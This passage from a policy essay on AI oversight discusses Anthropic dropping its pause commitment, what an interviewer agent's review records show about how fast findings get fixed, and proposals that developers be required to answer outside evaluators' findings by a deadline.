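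California's SB 53 may encourage companies to keep their safety frameworks vague, because a large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A violation would be clear if a company had promised to pause at a certain score, but very hard to prove if it had only promised to consider pausing.

Two months after the assessment, Anthropic dropped its most important commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and safety roadmaps.

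Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive. If several companies are about equally advanced, a pause by the most careful one may do little to reduce the overall danger, and that company could lose its influence over the others. But the change means that no test result can trigger a pause by itself. Anthropic must also judge that it is far enough ahead. That judgment depends on competitors' unpublished models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that its lead is too small. When competitors are close, even a terrible result would not oblige Anthropic to pause, so the test loses its value for informing that decision. The result could still lead to stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

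If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute complained that safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and urged Anthropic to reverse part of the new policy. An agreement among developers to pause at the same threshold would address Anthropic's objection, though someone would have to verify compliance.

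### When findings arrive faster than repairs

A company may want to act on a finding but lack the capacity. Zhang and Esposito's October 2026 study of an AI job interviewer, the source of the five-week estimate for how long a result stays useful, also compared the dates of the findings with the dates of the repairs. The firm, micro1, uses an agent called Zara to interview job applicants by video. The records came from ordinary quality testing, but few AI companies have let researchers see records of this kind.

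Reviewers scored recordings of interviews in 14 batches between late March and late August 2026. In that time the firm changed the agent's behaviour in production only three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. At least seven batches of interviews fell in the three months between the first two changes. The engineers' records contain 27 dated groups of code changes, but most of that work had to wait for a release.

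If findings pile up, the firm probably needs more engineers or faster releases, and paying for extra reviews would mostly add to the backlog. If engineers deal with each finding as it arrives and then wait for the next, more frequent reviews could help. We can't tell from micro1's records which was true there, because they show when engineers changed the code but not which findings were waiting.

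The agent did improve. The share of interviews with a fault in the structure of the conversation fell from 63% to 23%, and complaints about interviews fell relative to other technical complaints. But most of the fall in structural faults happened between 9 May and 1 June, when the firm made no production change, so the reviews may not have caused it. Settings outside the code records, a silent update by the supplier of the underlying model, or a change in the mix of applicants could have contributed. Zhang and Esposito conclude that they can't identify the effect of the evaluations, because they had no similar, unevaluated agent for comparison.

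This is the same difficulty as with silent fixes, seen from inside a company. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken an improvement with other causes for a response to the reviews.

A change of reviewers can also hide an improvement. A stricter reviewer joined in May, and the raw average stayed flat for the whole period. Zhang and Esposito found a steady improvement only after correcting for the reviewers' severity. Anyone retesting a model to check whether its developer has fixed a problem should therefore have the same people, or the same version of an automated grader, score at least some of both tests.

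### Industries where a finding requires a reply

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. More tests would only partly close that gap. Miranda Bogen led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

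One such tool is a duty to answer. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash and makes a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it can see who has refused and why. Drug regulation goes further. If Food and Drug Administration inspectors find serious violations at a factory, the agency can send a warning letter asking for a written correction plan within 15 working days, and can go to court if the manufacturer doesn't fix the problem.

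The Belfer Center team made a similar comparison with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. For AI, the simplest version would require a developer to answer any serious outside finding by a deadline. The developer could say that it had fixed the problem, would fix it by a certain date, disputed the finding, or accepted the risk. The evaluator would retest any claimed fix. Developers could send sensitive details to a government institute and publish only which of the four answers they gave.

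This would cost far less than most regulation, and it would replace the unknown number in the Belfer calculation with a record. It also allows for mistaken findings. A developer that had to change its product after every adverse report would sometimes make it worse because of a bad test, and the June shutdown shows how much damage a government can do by acting before anyone has checked the evidence. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own technical resources and a range of emergency powers, so that officials have options other than doing nothing and taking a model away from everyone.
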